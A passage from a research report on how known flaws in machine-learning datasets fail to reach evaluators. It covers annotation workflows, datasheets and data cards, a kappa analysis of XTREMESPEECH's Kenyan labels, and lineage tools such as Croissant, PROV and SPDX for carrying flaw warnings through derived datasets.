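Workers at these companies passed only certain kinds of questions upward. In Buenos Aires, an annotator who was unsure which label to use asked a reviewer, who asked the team leader, who asked the quality department, which asked the client. The client's answer was final. One reviewer recalled being entirely sure of an interpretation until the client corrected it, and took the correction as proof that the interpretation had been wrong. The companies did not document most of these steps. When an experienced reviewer and the client disagree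 about a case, its label is debatable, but evaluators cannot see this from the dataset, which shows only an ordinary label after the correction.

Doubts about the labels themselves rarely came up. In one project in Sofia, annotators sorted faces from phone photographs by sex, age and ethnicity, using seven ethnic categories. Nearly all the company's workers were refugees from the Middle East, and the list had no obvious category for them. Yet the annotator who managed the project found it easier than other projects because nobody had asked questions about it. An intern at the company thought clients would prefer an outsourcing company "that doesn't ask too many questions".

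Workers on online platforms have stronger reasons to keep quiet. For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), two researchers conducted 55 interviews and analysed 210 instruction documents, mostly from three platforms operating in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Buenos Aires. Some of the instructions threatened workers with a ban from the task or with no pay for inaccurate work, where the client defined accuracy. A worker who thinks that an instruction is mistaken does best to follow it. (The Buenos Aires company may well be the one that Miceli and colleagues visited, as the fieldwork dates overlap, so these are probably not two fully independent sets of evidence.)

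*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) allows a rough comparison. Its researchers commissioned conversations from internal annotators, who could talk to them directly, and external annotators, whom they could reach only indirectly. The external group never sent any feedback on the training materials, but many of the faults in its early conversations were ones the internal annotators had already reported. Both groups seem to have run into the same problems, but only the internal group had a way to report them. The groups may have differed in other ways, since the researchers did not set this up as an experiment. The fix took little effort. The researchers used the internal annotators' comments to improve the video tutorials and guidelines for the external group.

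A channel for complaints does not require constant consultation. *Reimagining Data Work*, a 2026 study of annotation workshops, concludes that participants should decide how involved to be, because more involvement at more stages is not always better for them.

### Knowledge that leaves with people

Nahar and colleagues interviewed a model builder who worked with shared databases in which a row could have 4,000 or 10,000 features, and who said that nobody could keep track of them. People kept undocumented details in their heads. Staff at another organisation said that because of poor documentation, they lost knowledge, and even a model, when colleagues left. They were talking about code and models, so this is only indirect evidence that knowledge of data flaws is lost in the same way. At the annotation company in Sofia, the questions and answers about a project went into a Slack channel,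 which a later user of the dataset would be unlikely to see.

Teams can lose knowledge of a dataset's flaws even when nobody leaves. In *SIEVE*, Mbodji, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 software-engineering researchers and three AI engineers about datasets of computer code. Teams often spent time on a dataset, found it was not good enough and dropped it. They rarely reported the problem, and many could not later remember the dataset's name. They were more likely to remember datasets that a reviewer had criticised or that peers had reused. Even teams within the same research group did not warn each other.

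If that pattern is common, people keep discovering the same flaw, and each assumes it is their own bad luck. But the evidence is thin. Mbodji and colleagues summarize the interviews in a short table and a paragraph, without saying how many people reported each problem, and use the interviews to argue for their own certification scheme.

Brief notes can prevent the loss of data. A robotics developer in the study by Sambasivan and colleagues lost four months of medical data because the notes describing it were missing and collaborators had changed its format without understanding the context. Two others, who were collecting data in a Nordic ocean environment, had planned their record-keeping in advance. When they later found a fault, a note of when the team had stopped for lunch helped them diagnose it and save a large part of the dataset.

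### Legal and commercial caution

The interviews provide only weak evidence that companies avoid putting data flaws in writing because a rival, a regulator or a plaintiff might read about them.

Studies show that companies treat their data as sensitive. One client of the Sofia company asked Miceli and colleagues not to publish its labels for car damage, which it considered a strategic advantage. Qian and colleagues report that staff at Google share data with directors and legal teams, who review high-stakes safety data before training. In the study by Gopinath and colleagues, a participant who works on language models said that the difficulty of telling legal from illegal training data can paralyse the work. A developer in that position has little to gain from writing down in detail where the data came from.

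The evidence lacks a case of someone leaving a flaw out of a document because a lawyer or sales manager advised it. Interviews may be the wrong place to look for one, since employees have obvious reasons not to tell a researcher about such advice. Nahar and colleagues note that developers on government-related projects were more likely to decline interviews. The best evidence on this point is still the Scale AI documents that reached the press, in which the company had recorded the problem. If that case is typical, commercial caution does less to stop people from recording flaws than to stop those records from reaching outsiders.

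### Data teams do not know what the test is for

Data teams often don't know how others will use their data, so they can't be expected to pick out the right warnings. A participant in the study by Nahar and colleagues admitted that data collectors do not always get an overview of the project. At the Sofia company, the annotator who managed the car-damage project could not say what the labels were for, and the founder had only a rough idea that they would go into an app for insurers.

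Data that seems fine to the person collecting it may be unusable. In one wildlife project, field partners often left a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes, which made the data useless to the model. In a healthcare project in India, at least a quarter of the doctors' recordings were under ten minutes, too short to analyse, and the developers had to explain why length mattered. Developers in the rare projects that trained their field partners told Sambasivan and colleagues that the data improved. This suggests that ignorance of the data's purpose was part of the problem, although the reports come from the developers who organised the training.

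Explaining a dataset's purpose is harder when people later use the data for something else. Every dataset creator Orr and Crawford interviewed had seen their data used in unexpected ways. One had published product reviews for research on recommendation systems, but other people used them to study sentiment in text. A warning written for recommendation research might not help someone studying sentiment.

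A product owner who analyses car crash data told Gopinath and colleagues that the worst crashes destroy the recording hardware, so those crashes never enter the dataset. A team can study 10,000 crashes and still lack the most important tenth, which by the product owner's figures accounts for 95% of the fatal accidents. An engineer who designs the recorder could probably have predicted this gap. But whoever uses the data to decide whether a car is safe most needs to know about it, and may have no reason to ask about the recorder.

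### What interviews cannot count

None of this gives a rate for any of the six steps. The 92% figure for data cascades is the share of people who had experienced at least one, not the share of projects or flaws. People who have worked on more projects have had more chances to experience one, so the risk per project could be much lower than 92%. Assuming every project carries the same risk, that risk would be about 22% if each person had ten projects in mind, and about 57% if each had three.

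The regional figures are even weaker evidence because the groups are small. Documentation cascades affected five of the 14 interviewees in East and West Africa (36%) and two of the 16 in the United States (13%).

Recruitment and memory also distort the count, probably in both directions. Most of these researchers recruited through professional networks, which may attract people who have problems to report. On the other hand, interviewees can only describe cascades that somebody traced back to the data. They would not bring up a model that scored well because of a flaw nobody mentioned, or datasets whose names they have forgotten.

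The interviews give scattered examples of what was lost, such as the four months of robotics data, but no way to calculate the total. Measuring it would take a different kind of study, in which researchers start from a list of flaws that data teams had already identified, ask the evaluators of each resulting model which ones they had heard of, and check whether knowing about them changed any test.

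## Datasheets and data cards: what they record and whether readers act on it

Many of the people interviewed kept what they knew about their data in their heads or in a chat channel. The usual remedy is a standard document that the data team fills in and publishes with the dataset. If it works, it completes the first two of the six steps, recording a flaw and attaching the note to the data. The best-known formats are datasheets, data statements, the Dataset Nutrition Label and data cards.

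### Four formats

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their version for data is a list of questions that the dataset's creators answer in prose. The list that Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) used in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* has 51 questions in seven sections.

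| Section | Questions | Answers that could bring out a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | The task the creators had in mind |
| Composition | 16 | Errors, noise and duplicates; missing information; how well a sample represents the whole; which groups of people appear, and in what proportions |
| Collection process | 11 | Whether values were observed directly or inferred from something else, and whether anyone checked them |
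| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 3 | What the team removed or changed, and whether the raw data survive |
| Uses | 5 | Anything that might affect future uses; tasks to avoid |
| Distribution | 6 | Mostly licences and legal restrictions |
| Maintenance | 7 | Whom to contact, and whether there is an erratum |

Honest answers to a datasheet's questions would expose several of the flaws described so far. The composition section would reveal the ages of the patients in the children's pneumonia X-rays. The question about inferred values would expose a proxy label, and the one about duplicates might catch leakage. But the datasheet has no explicit question about how often annotators agreed with each other, and none that covers the reward signals used to train today's language models. The natural place for a flaw found after release is the erratum, a single question that calls for a link.

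The comparison with electronics also flatters dataset datasheets slightly. International standards specify how manufacturers test a component, so its datasheet reports measurements that a buyer could repeat. A dataset's datasheet depends on what its creators know and are willing to write, and Gebru and colleagues state that it does not verify what the dataset contains.

The researchers revised the questions after testing them with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions when these were grouped together, so the researchers spread them through the other sections. After feedback from outside lawyers, they also replaced questions about compliance with factual ones that need no legal judgement. This is slight evidence of a legal caution that rarely comes up in interviews, although the lawyers were commenting on a form, not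 on a particular flaw.

Bender and Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 for collections of text and speech. They are meant to let readers judge how far results will generalise, so most of the headings concern people and language. *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2022) presents the XTREMESPEECH collection and includes a data statement. The statement covers why the texts were chosen, the language varieties, the speakers, the annotators, the situation in which people wrote, and the characteristics of the text. The format is good for revealing collection bias but has no heading for label errors.

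The Dataset Nutrition Label, which Holland and colleagues also proposed in 2018, is modelled on the label on packaged food. It is meant for people choosing between datasets. Much of it consists of statistics that software calculates from the data, such as missing values and correlations that may point to a proxy, so it can show a flaw that nobody has reported. One module compares the data with a trusted reference dataset, which only helps if the reference is accurate. According to Heger and colleagues, a second version adds alerts about licences and possible harms, and some of its questions come directly from datasheets.

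Google researchers released an early data card, a lighter form of datasheet, with the Open Images photo collection. In 2022, Pushkarna and colleagues set out the full Data Cards format, designed for readers with different levels of expertise. Teams can adapt the template to their own data, although its creators recognise that this makes cards harder to compare.

### How much of the form people fill in

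Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets, has its own version, the dataset card. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026), a review of dataset documentation tools, summarises a quantitative study of these cards. It found that the most popular datasets generally have a completed card, but the vast majority of datasets do not. Where a card exists, the fields about the data's structure and function are much more detailed than those about social, ethical and contextual considerations, which are nearly or completely empty.

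An evaluator who tests on a well-known benchmark will therefore probably find a card, while one tracing an obscure training set may find none. Even a well-kept card probably has little detail in the section where a warning such as "children only" would go. Requiring documentation does not seem to reduce this unevenness. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, requires it for submissions, but a second study that the review summarises found just as much variation among the documents in the conference's datasets track.

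*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, published in August 2026, audited safety data in Hausa, Swahili and French. Only six of the 25 language slices had a published figure for annotator agreement on that language's own labels, and a minority had full annotation guidelines publicly available. The paper on one Hausa dataset doesn't give the dataset's size in any of the three versions the auditors checked.

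Model cards, the equivalent documents for models, have similar gaps. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) cites a study in which fewer than 30% of public model cards included evaluation results. Many also left out the model's limitations and the uses it was not designed for.

### What 14 practitioners wrote

In the summer of 2020, Heger and colleagues asked 14 people at one large technology company to complete a datasheet for a dataset they had recently worked with, and interviewed each person before and after. Of the 11 completed forms they analysed, only one had detailed answers throughout.

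The person who wrote that form spent five or six hours on it, though they spent much of that time noting where the company already kept each piece of information. The others took between half an hour and three hours. Most answered the first part of a question and ignored the request for details that followed. People who did not know an answer often left a blank or wrote "I'm unsure", and only one person asked a colleague to confirm anything.

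The two questions most likely to produce a warning worked poorly. When asked whether there were tasks for which no one should use the data, five people gave some version of "no", and others mentioned only restrictions in company policy or regulations. One participant found the question about anything that might affect future uses too broad, and another replied that they "cannot predict the future".

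That complaint is reasonable, and Gebru and colleagues accept that creators cannot anticipate every use. But a data team can describe the flaws in its data without knowing who will use it, and leave the evaluator to work out whether they matter for a particular test. Some of this knowledge already exists. One participant admitted that data scientists fall short in documenting the biases they know about.

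No participant in the study could answer every question. People who worked with finished datasets could not explain how the data had been collected, and people who worked near the source struggled with the questions on preprocessing and labels. Many also wrote datasheets for their own use, and one participant thought a datasheet would be passed to another team only in "a corner case". If one person fills in a datasheet alone, it will omit what that person doesn't know, so a complete datasheet probably needs several authors.

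Heger and colleagues say their study is not an evaluation of datasheets. They gave participants every question at once in a 15-page Word document, while the original proposal has teams choose the relevant questions and answer them as the work proceeds. Ten of the 14 participants also chose data that kept arriving, which the questions were not designed for. The low quality of the answers still matters, because an employee with a deadline and no obligation to document anything is in much the same position as the participants. Most participants liked the idea of documenting data, and one recalled very useful data that had become "useless just because there was no documentation on it".

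### Whether readers act differently

A completed datasheet helps only if someone reads it and acts on it. In the doctoral dissertation *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) studied whether measures like datasheets help engineers notice and deal with ethical concerns. In the experiment, data scientists and machine-learning engineers thought aloud about a dataset and an imagined project that would use it. Some of them had a datasheet, and as Heger and colleagues describe the results, they mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the others.

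Winecoff and Bogen's summary is less encouraging. Many of the people without a datasheet raised similar concerns once the researcher prompted them, and both groups struggled to turn their concerns into a concrete plan. The datasheet seems to have helped people understand the problem (the fifth step), but not noticeably to act on it (the sixth). If a pointed question gives much of the same benefit, an evaluator without a datasheet may learn a lot by asking the data team what is wrong with the data.

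Datasheets would probably help less outside the experiment, for two reasons. Boyd wrote the datasheet, so participants read a much better document than most of those Heger and colleagues collected. Boyd also measured how many ethical concerns participants raised and when, not whether they discovered that a test score was misleading. A reader might notice that a dataset raises privacy problems and still miss that its labels record something other than the disease.

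Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks, for data, models and whole systems, and 22 empirical studies. They classed 26 of the frameworks as evaluated only by a worked example, in which someone filled in the form for a real or imaginary case, and another four as not evaluated at all. The original proposals for datasheets, data statements and the nutrition label are among the 26, while Data Cards came with a study of practitioners at work. A worked example shows that someone can complete the form, but not what readers do with it. Winecoff and Bogen conclude that direct evidence linking documentation to better governance is limited.

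The studies they cite do suggest why readers might not act. In one, many non-technical practitioners who used a model's documentation to assess its risks could not identify the model's basic purpose. In another, machine-learning experts cared most about what a healthcare dataset contained, while medical experts cared most about how clinicians had made the diagnoses and collected the data, so a page written for one group may not help the other. Many practitioners only skim a document before asking for a meeting, which works inside a company but not for an outside evaluator who has no one to ask.

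Practitioners who record a concern may also lack authority over deadlines or what the organisation delivers, and a better form is unlikely to change that. An ethnographic study in the review found that business demands largely determined how one organisation documented its data, whatever the employees who labelled it believed.

The 2026 review covers 59 publications, mostly found through searches in February 2025. It counts 51 tools, 31 of them from 2022 to 2024, so the number of proposals has grown quickly. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues found that the initial proposals generally offered no evidence that their designs made datasets more transparent or easier to scrutinise. The proposals for 30 of the 51 tools did not mention involving the intended users or other affected people in the design. Ten involved them, and only two described building their views into the tool.

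The two reviews cover many of the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. Neither review shows that documentation fails. A team that writes down a flaw is plausibly better placed to deal with it than one that does not, and Boyd's result supports this. But the claim that datasheets lead evaluators to run different tests is still largely unsupported.

### How a good document can mislead

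XTREMESPEECH, the collection of hostile online speech from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya, has a full data statement, and local fact-checkers both gathered and labelled the passages. As the earlier discussion noted, agreement on the Kenyan slice was only 0.13. This figure is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in the proportions they actually used.

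Suppose two annotators sort the same 100 posts into "keep" and "remove". Each marks 50 posts for removal, and they agree on 41 removals and 41 posts to keep, so their observed agreement is 82%. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%, of the posts. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.64.

In the second case, each annotator marks only ten posts for removal. They agree on one removal and on 81 posts to keep, again 82%. But the agreement expected by chance is now 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, also 82%, so kappa is 0. The annotators agree often because most posts are harmless, but they rarely agree on which posts to remove.

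In XTREMESPEECH, annotators sorted each passage into one of three levels: derogatory, exclusionary (roughly, inciting discrimination) or dangerous (roughly, inciting violence). The table shows how often a second annotator agreed with the first. The chance-agreement column comes from rearranging the formula.

| Slice | Observed agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 85.9% | 85% | 0.08 |
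| Germany | 68.2% | 51% | 0.35 |
| India | 39.6% | 32% | 0.11 |
| Kenya | 58.1% | 52% | 0.13 |
| Whole collection | 63.0% | 52% | 0.23 |

Brazil has the highest observed agreement but the lowest kappa, because nearly all its passages are derogatory. Kenya is not the worst slice, but the August 2026 audit singled it out because the auditors were looking for data in Swahili and had no reason to score Brazil or India.

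A careful reader could still miss all this. The body of the paper gives the overall kappa of 0.23, and an appendix gives the figures for each country. The data statement, in a different appendix, contains no agreement figure. The text introducing the table calls the Kenyan and German scores acceptable. That description may be based on another measure in the same table, the intraclass correlation, on which Kenya scores 0.47. The paper calls the overall figure of 0.41 on that measure "fair".

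The low kappa may have causes other than careless annotation. Maronikolakis and colleagues point out that the collection contains no neutral posts, so annotators faced only the hard decisions, and that the labels are very unevenly distributed, which tends to lower kappa. The auditors suspect the categories, which may make distinctions that Kenyan annotators do not share. Some disagreements also arose because one annotator counted the Kikuyu and Kalenjin, two powerful ethnic groups, as minorities and the other did not. The team agreed on a new category and relabelled the affected passages, so the published labels may be more consistent than the kappa of 0.13 suggests.

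The disagreement between annotators, whatever its cause, affects how to interpret a model's test scores on these passages. The second annotator matched the first on 69.4% of the passages that needed only moderation and 43.0% of those that called for removal. mBERT, a language model trained on the collection, scored 86.5 and 61.4 on the same two groups. The measures differ, since the paper reports the model's results as F1 scores, which also account for false alarms, but the model appears to match the recorded labels better than a trained local fact-checker does. It may have learned the habits of the two Kenyan annotators along with the task.

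The data statement can also mislead readers about language, because it lists Swahili and English without proportions. Of the 5,181 Kenyan passages, 405 are in Swahili alone, 2,695 are in English alone and the rest mix the two. If someone tests a model's Swahili on the whole slice, more than half of the passages will contain no Swahili.

The audit found other ways that seemingly sound descriptions can mislead. One benchmark's paper describes 986 Hausa items, but the release contains 300. Another collection presents ten African languages as comparably covered, but its Hausa policy documents scored 66.37 for translation quality, below its creators' threshold of 70. The Swahili documents from the same process scored 93.30.

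A short answer can hide whether anyone checked for a problem. If a datasheet answers the question about errors with "none", the team may have checked 5,000 items, or it may never have looked. Winecoff and Bogen cite practitioners who misunderstood how bias could enter their work and wrote that bias was not relevant. A blank would have been more useful, because readers can see that it needs following up. Complete documentation can also state something false without qualification, as the documentation of the UCI heart data did for more than 30 years.

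### The burden, and whether software can carry it

The main objection to datasheets and data cards is the work they take. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues cite an estimate of six to 24 hours to create a template for FactSheets, a related format for AI systems. One interviewee told Heger and colleagues that "my job is to ship stuff" and that nobody rewarded paperwork. Practitioners in several studies asked for as much automation as possible.

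Of the 51 tools in the 2026 review, 25 rely on people to write the document, 17 combine human text with software and nine are almost fully automatic. Some of the tools now use language models. DataDoc Analyzer extracts information from a dataset's existing documentation and takes about a minute on a document it has not seen before.

Software is well suited to some of this work. It can count rows, find duplicates and missing values, record which version of the data a team used, and repeat these checks whenever the data change. People are slow at such checks, and the results soon go out of date. A count of duplicates would have shown that the Kaggle copy of the heart-disease data lists the same patients several times.

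Known flaws are hard to document automatically, because a language model that drafts a datasheet from a paper and a code repository can only use what someone has written in those sources. If annotators raised their doubts in a chat channel, or nobody asked patrollers what the poaching records lacked, the draft will omit those flaws and may still look complete. Winecoff and Bogen note that it is difficult to automate documentation of the reasons behind design decisions, which reviewers often need most. They also warn that the parts people must write by hand are the most likely to become outdated.

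Language models can also add errors. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues cite hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact, as a reason to keep people checking the results. They also argue that automation often moves work to someone else instead of removing it. Their warning doesn't include a measured error rate. A useful measurement would start from flaws the data team has already identified, and count how many a draft omits and how many of its statements are false. Omissions matter more here because a reviewer who checks every statement in the draft may still not notice what is missing.

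Gebru and colleagues reject automatic drafting for a different reason, which is that the exercise is meant to make creators think. Interviews by Heger and colleagues lend this a little support, since some participants said the questions had prompted them to think critically, even about other datasets. But the argument is weaker for the many questions with purely factual answers, and a team that uses its limited patience to count rows has less left for describing flaws.

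It would be sensible for software to fill in the facts and for people to write the warnings. It would also help if the data team added a short entry whenever someone found a flaw. The team would then not have to reconstruct two years of work from memory, or answer 51 questions before recording what an evaluator most needs to know.

### An entry for one flaw

An entry for a known flaw should let an outside reader decide whether the flaw affects a particular test. It needs to state the slice affected, the size of the problem, the direction it moves results, how it was found, the date, its current status, the person responsible, and a check that would reveal it. The direction is the easiest to forget, but without it, an evaluator who knows only that labels are "noisy" cannot tell whether a score is too high or too low.

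For the Kenyan passages in XTREMESPEECH, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Affected slice | All Kenyan passages (5,181 of 20,297), when used to test the three-level severity label |
| Size | Two annotators agreed on 58.1% of passages (kappa 0.13), and on 43.0% of those that called for removal |
| Direction of the effect | Too low for a model that judges well but differently from the original annotator; too high for a model that has learned that annotator's habits |
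| How it was found | The annotators labelled 2,500 of each other's passages without seeing the original labels |
| Date | Published March 2022 |
| Status | Partly addressed: the annotators relabelled passages affected by a dispute over ethnic groups. Agreement needs measuring again |
| Owner | A named contact in the research group at LMU Munich that created the data |
| Test that would show it | Score the Kenyan passages separately. Ask two new Kenyan annotators to label a sample, and compare the model's accuracy on passages where they agree and where they disagree |

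The paper already contained everything in the first five rows except the direction of the effect, which has to be worked out, but the information was spread over several tables and appendices. Someone who knows the data can put it in one place in a few minutes, but this could take an outsider an afternoon.

The entry can change how an evaluator reads a result. Suppose a moderation model assigns the recorded severity level to 68% of the German passages and 58% of the Kenyan ones. Those figures almost exactly match how often the second annotator agreed with the first in each country, so the gap may come entirely from the labels. Someone with only the data statement would probably report that the model performs worse on Kenyan speech, and might ask for more Kenyan training data. If the labels are the cause, more data labelled the same way would not close the gap.

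## Metadata and lineage tools that carry a warning with the data

An entry about the Kenyan passages in XTREMESPEECH only helps an evaluator if it stays with those passages. If a developer copies the passages into a larger collection and trains a model on it, the entry may not be copied with them. Metadata and lineage tools are meant to prevent this by storing facts about a dataset in a machine-readable file, with links to the datasets it came from, so that a program can look up the warnings on all of the dataset's ancestors. These tools mainly address the third of the six steps, carrying the note.

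### Croissant and PROV

Croissant is a metadata format for machine-learning datasets from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. A Croissant file lists the dataset's name, licence, creators, files and columns. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), which defines version 1.1, also provides for checksums, which are codes calculated from a file's contents. A copy has the same checksum as the original even if it has been renamed, but not if a single label has been changed.

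The core Croissant format has no dataset-level field for known flaws. A separate responsible-AI extension, MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024), adds one free-text field for biases and another for limitations, such as quality problems and uses to avoid. In an example from FAIR², a scheme for documenting research data, the limitations field reads "Labels may be noisy for low-light scenes." Software can copy that sentence, but it can't use it to calculate how many labels are wrong or determine whether a later correction fixed them.

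MLCommons recommends recording lineage with PROV, a vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). PROV describes the history of data in terms of entities (such as datasets), activities (such as filtering) and agents (the people or software responsible). The term `wasDerivedFrom` links a dataset to its source, and `wasGeneratedBy` links it to the activity that produced it, but PROV has no term for a flaw. In a Croissant file, PROV terms can apply to a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value, so the file can record which annotator chose each label.

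The following lines could come from the Croissant file of an imaginary collection that includes XTREMESPEECH:

```
"name": "moderation-mix",
"prov:wasDerivedFrom": {"@id": "https://example.org/xtremespeech"},
"rai:dataLimitations": "Kenyan slice: two annotators agreed on 58.1% of passages (kappa 0.13)."
```

A program could read the warning here, or follow the link and read the warnings on XTREMESPEECH itself. Following the link is safer, because someone may report a new flaw in the source after the mix is released. But the specification does not require software to do either, and it leaves the interpretation of outside terms such as PROV's to whoever uses the file. MLCommons (2026) reports that the main machine-learning frameworks, including TensorFlow and PyTorch, can load Croissant datasets directly. Loading a dataset requires the file locations and a description of the columns, but it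 does not require displaying the limitations to anyone.

Warnings about label errors can be made more durable. Croissant lets a data team attach extra information to individual values, so the team could add a column that names the known flaw in each affected item. If someone later takes only some of the rows, the warnings stay with them as long as that person keeps the column.

The strongest push to fill in the warning fields comes from the NeurIPS conference. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that every dataset submission must include responsible-AI metadata. NeurIPS's required fields include limitations, biases and source datasets, and omitting them may be grounds for rejection. In its *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, NeurIPS tells authors to name parent datasets partly because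 "inherited biases or restrictions travel with the data".

The NeurIPS validator checks that the file has the right format, that the required fields are present and that the data loads. A file whose limitations field contains only "none known" would presumably pass, so reviewers would have to notice the problem themselves.

### Pipelines, bills of materials and provenance standards

People forget to write lineage down, so some tools record it automatically. OpenLineage is an open standard for software that moves and transforms data. Each time a job runs, the software sends a message listing the datasets the job read and wrote. The message can include the results of automatic quality checks, such as whether a column has missing values. A company can also define extra fields, such as one for known flaws. These records usually stay on the company's servers, where an outside evaluator can't see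 them.

The closest existing practice to passing on a data flaw comes from computer security. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so that when someone finds a security hole in one, the program's owners can tell that they are affected. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also cover models and datasets.

SPDX has optional text fields for a dataset's known biases and noise, and it can record that a model was trained or tested on a particular dataset. However, the conformance rules in its *Dataset* profile concern only licences, so a file can meet them without mentioning a flaw. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes a trial version with 76 relationship types, up from 59. These may make the links between datasets and models more precise, but a link does not describe a dataset's flaws.

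In CycloneDX 1.7, a model card can list the model's known technical limitations and point to the training dataset as a separate component. Only models may have a card, a rule repeated in the documentation of SBoM, a programming library for CycloneDX files. The data team would therefore have to put a warning in the dataset's general description or rely on each model developer to copy it onto a card.

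The same gap exists in the minimum elements for AI bills of materials that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May. This voluntary list has ten elements for each dataset, including its provenance, licence and checksum, but none for known errors or biases. The list puts known weaknesses under the description of the model instead. One element covers datasets "largely derived" from another. A source that supplies a quarter of a mix might not qualify, though it could still appear under provenance.

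The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published provenance standards in 2024 for businesses that buy or share data. Their fields cover where data came from, who consented to its use and what the buyer may do with it. A buyer could use these fields to trace a faulty batch to its supplier, but the standards have no dedicated field for recording the fault.

In the Data Provenance Initiative, volunteer researchers reconstruct the history of datasets already in use. Its first audit, from 2023, covered more than 1,800 text datasets and found that hosting sites often omitted the licence or gave the wrong one. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024), Longpre and colleagues traced datasets to their sources and found that fewer than 33% of the datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial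 restrictions. The first figure counts datasets and the second counts content, so the difference between them is not the share of restrictions lost. Still, a licence restriction is a kind of warning, and many of these restrictions evidently did not carry over from the source to the derived dataset. Warnings about quality have less legal force and may well be lost more often.

| Tool | Place for a known flaw | Who produces the record | Who or what reads it |
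|---|---|---|---|
| Croissant 1.1, core format | No dedicated field | Hosting platforms and dataset creators | Data loaders and search engines |
| Croissant's responsible-AI extension | Free text | Dataset creators | Reviewers and prospective users |
| PROV | None | Whoever writes the metadata | Auditors and tracing software |
| OpenLineage | Check results and custom fields | Pipeline software | Data engineers |
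| SPDX | Optional text on bias and noise | Software and model producers | Security and legal staff |
| CycloneDX 1.7 | Dedicated field for models only | Software and model producers | Security staff |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | No dedicated field | Data suppliers | Buyers and compliance staff |
| Data Provenance Initiative | None; focuses on sources and licences | Volunteer researchers | Developers choosing datasets |

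### Passing a mark from one dataset to the next

Once the links exist, software can find everything that a flaw might affect. It uses a graph in which each dataset version and each model is a node, with arrows to everything made from it. Reward signals need nodes too, or the software would have nowhere to start tracing a flaw like the one behind ChatGPT's goblins.

1. When someone identifies a flaw, mark the node where it arose. The mark includes an identifier for the flaw, the affected slice, the size of the problem and a link to the full entry.
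2. Follow each arrow out of the marked node and check the record of that processing step.
3. If the record shows that the step removed the flaw, stop there. Otherwise, copy the mark to the next node.
4. Repeat from each newly marked node, skipping nodes that already have the mark, until there are none left to visit.
5. Run the procedure again whenever someone adds an arrow or reports a flaw.

Let m(v) be 1 if node v has the mark and 0 if it does not. The node where the flaw arose has m = 1. For any other node,

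m(v) = the largest value of m(u) × k(u, v) over all parents u of v

where k(u, v) is 0 if a recorded step between u and v removed the flaw, and 1 otherwise. Taking the largest value means that one uncleared path is enough. If a mix contains both the raw version of a dataset and a cleaned one, the mix keeps the mark. Because k is 1 unless someone has recorded a fix, a missing record leaves the warning in place. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of nodes and arrows, so a graph of 100,000 models is no trouble for an ordinary computer.

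A test can also be a node, with one arrow from the model and another from the test set. If the same mark reaches the test along both arrows, the training and test data share the flaw, as with the chest drains in the NIH X-rays, and the score may be too high. If the mark comes only from the test set, the evaluator should check the scoring, but the graph gives no evidence that the model learned the flaw.

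### How much of the flaw is left

The mark should also include the size of the flaw at each node. Suppose a developer builds a training mix of 1,000,000 items, and 250,000 of them come from a source with 4% wrong labels. That source contributes 10,000 wrong labels, or 1% of the mix. A filter then removes 60% of the bad items, which leaves 4,000 among 994,000, or about 0.4%. In general,

remaining share ≈ w × e × (1 − r)

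where w is the source's share of the mix, e its error rate and r the share of its bad items that the filter removes. Here that is 0.25 × 0.04 × 0.40, or 0.4%. The formula ignores the slight shrinkage of the mix, assumes that the filter removes no good items, and counts errors from this source only.

The filter has reduced the flaw but not removed it, so the mark stays. The figure of 0.4% can also mislead, because 4,000 of the 244,000 labels remaining in the source are wrong, or 1.6%. If that source supplied all the Swahili in the mix, someone testing the model's Swahili needs the higher figure. The order and frequency of training matter too. If the developer runs through this source three times and everything else once, the model sees 12,000 wrong labels among 1,482,000 items, or about 0.8%.

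The value of r is the weakest part of the calculation, because measuring it requires labels already known to be right or wrong. In the RVL-CDIP audit, the best automatic detection method caught only 22.8% of the wrong labels. A filter with that rate would leave about 0.8% of the mix affected, roughly twice the figure in the example.

Lineage tools should not carry the percentage of wrong labels past the model trained on the data. From that point on, the warning is only a reason to run a test. Training on data with 0.4% wrong labels does not make 0.4% of a model's answers wrong, because a model may learn consistent mistakes but be largely unaffected by scattered ones.

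### Where the marks go astray

If a developer merges two datasets without recording it, the lineage graph has no arrow for passing a mark to the merged dataset. Worse, the merged dataset then looks the same as one that someone has checked and found clean. Software can prevent this confusion by giving any node with an incomplete history a third status, "unknown", and passing it on in the same way as a mark.

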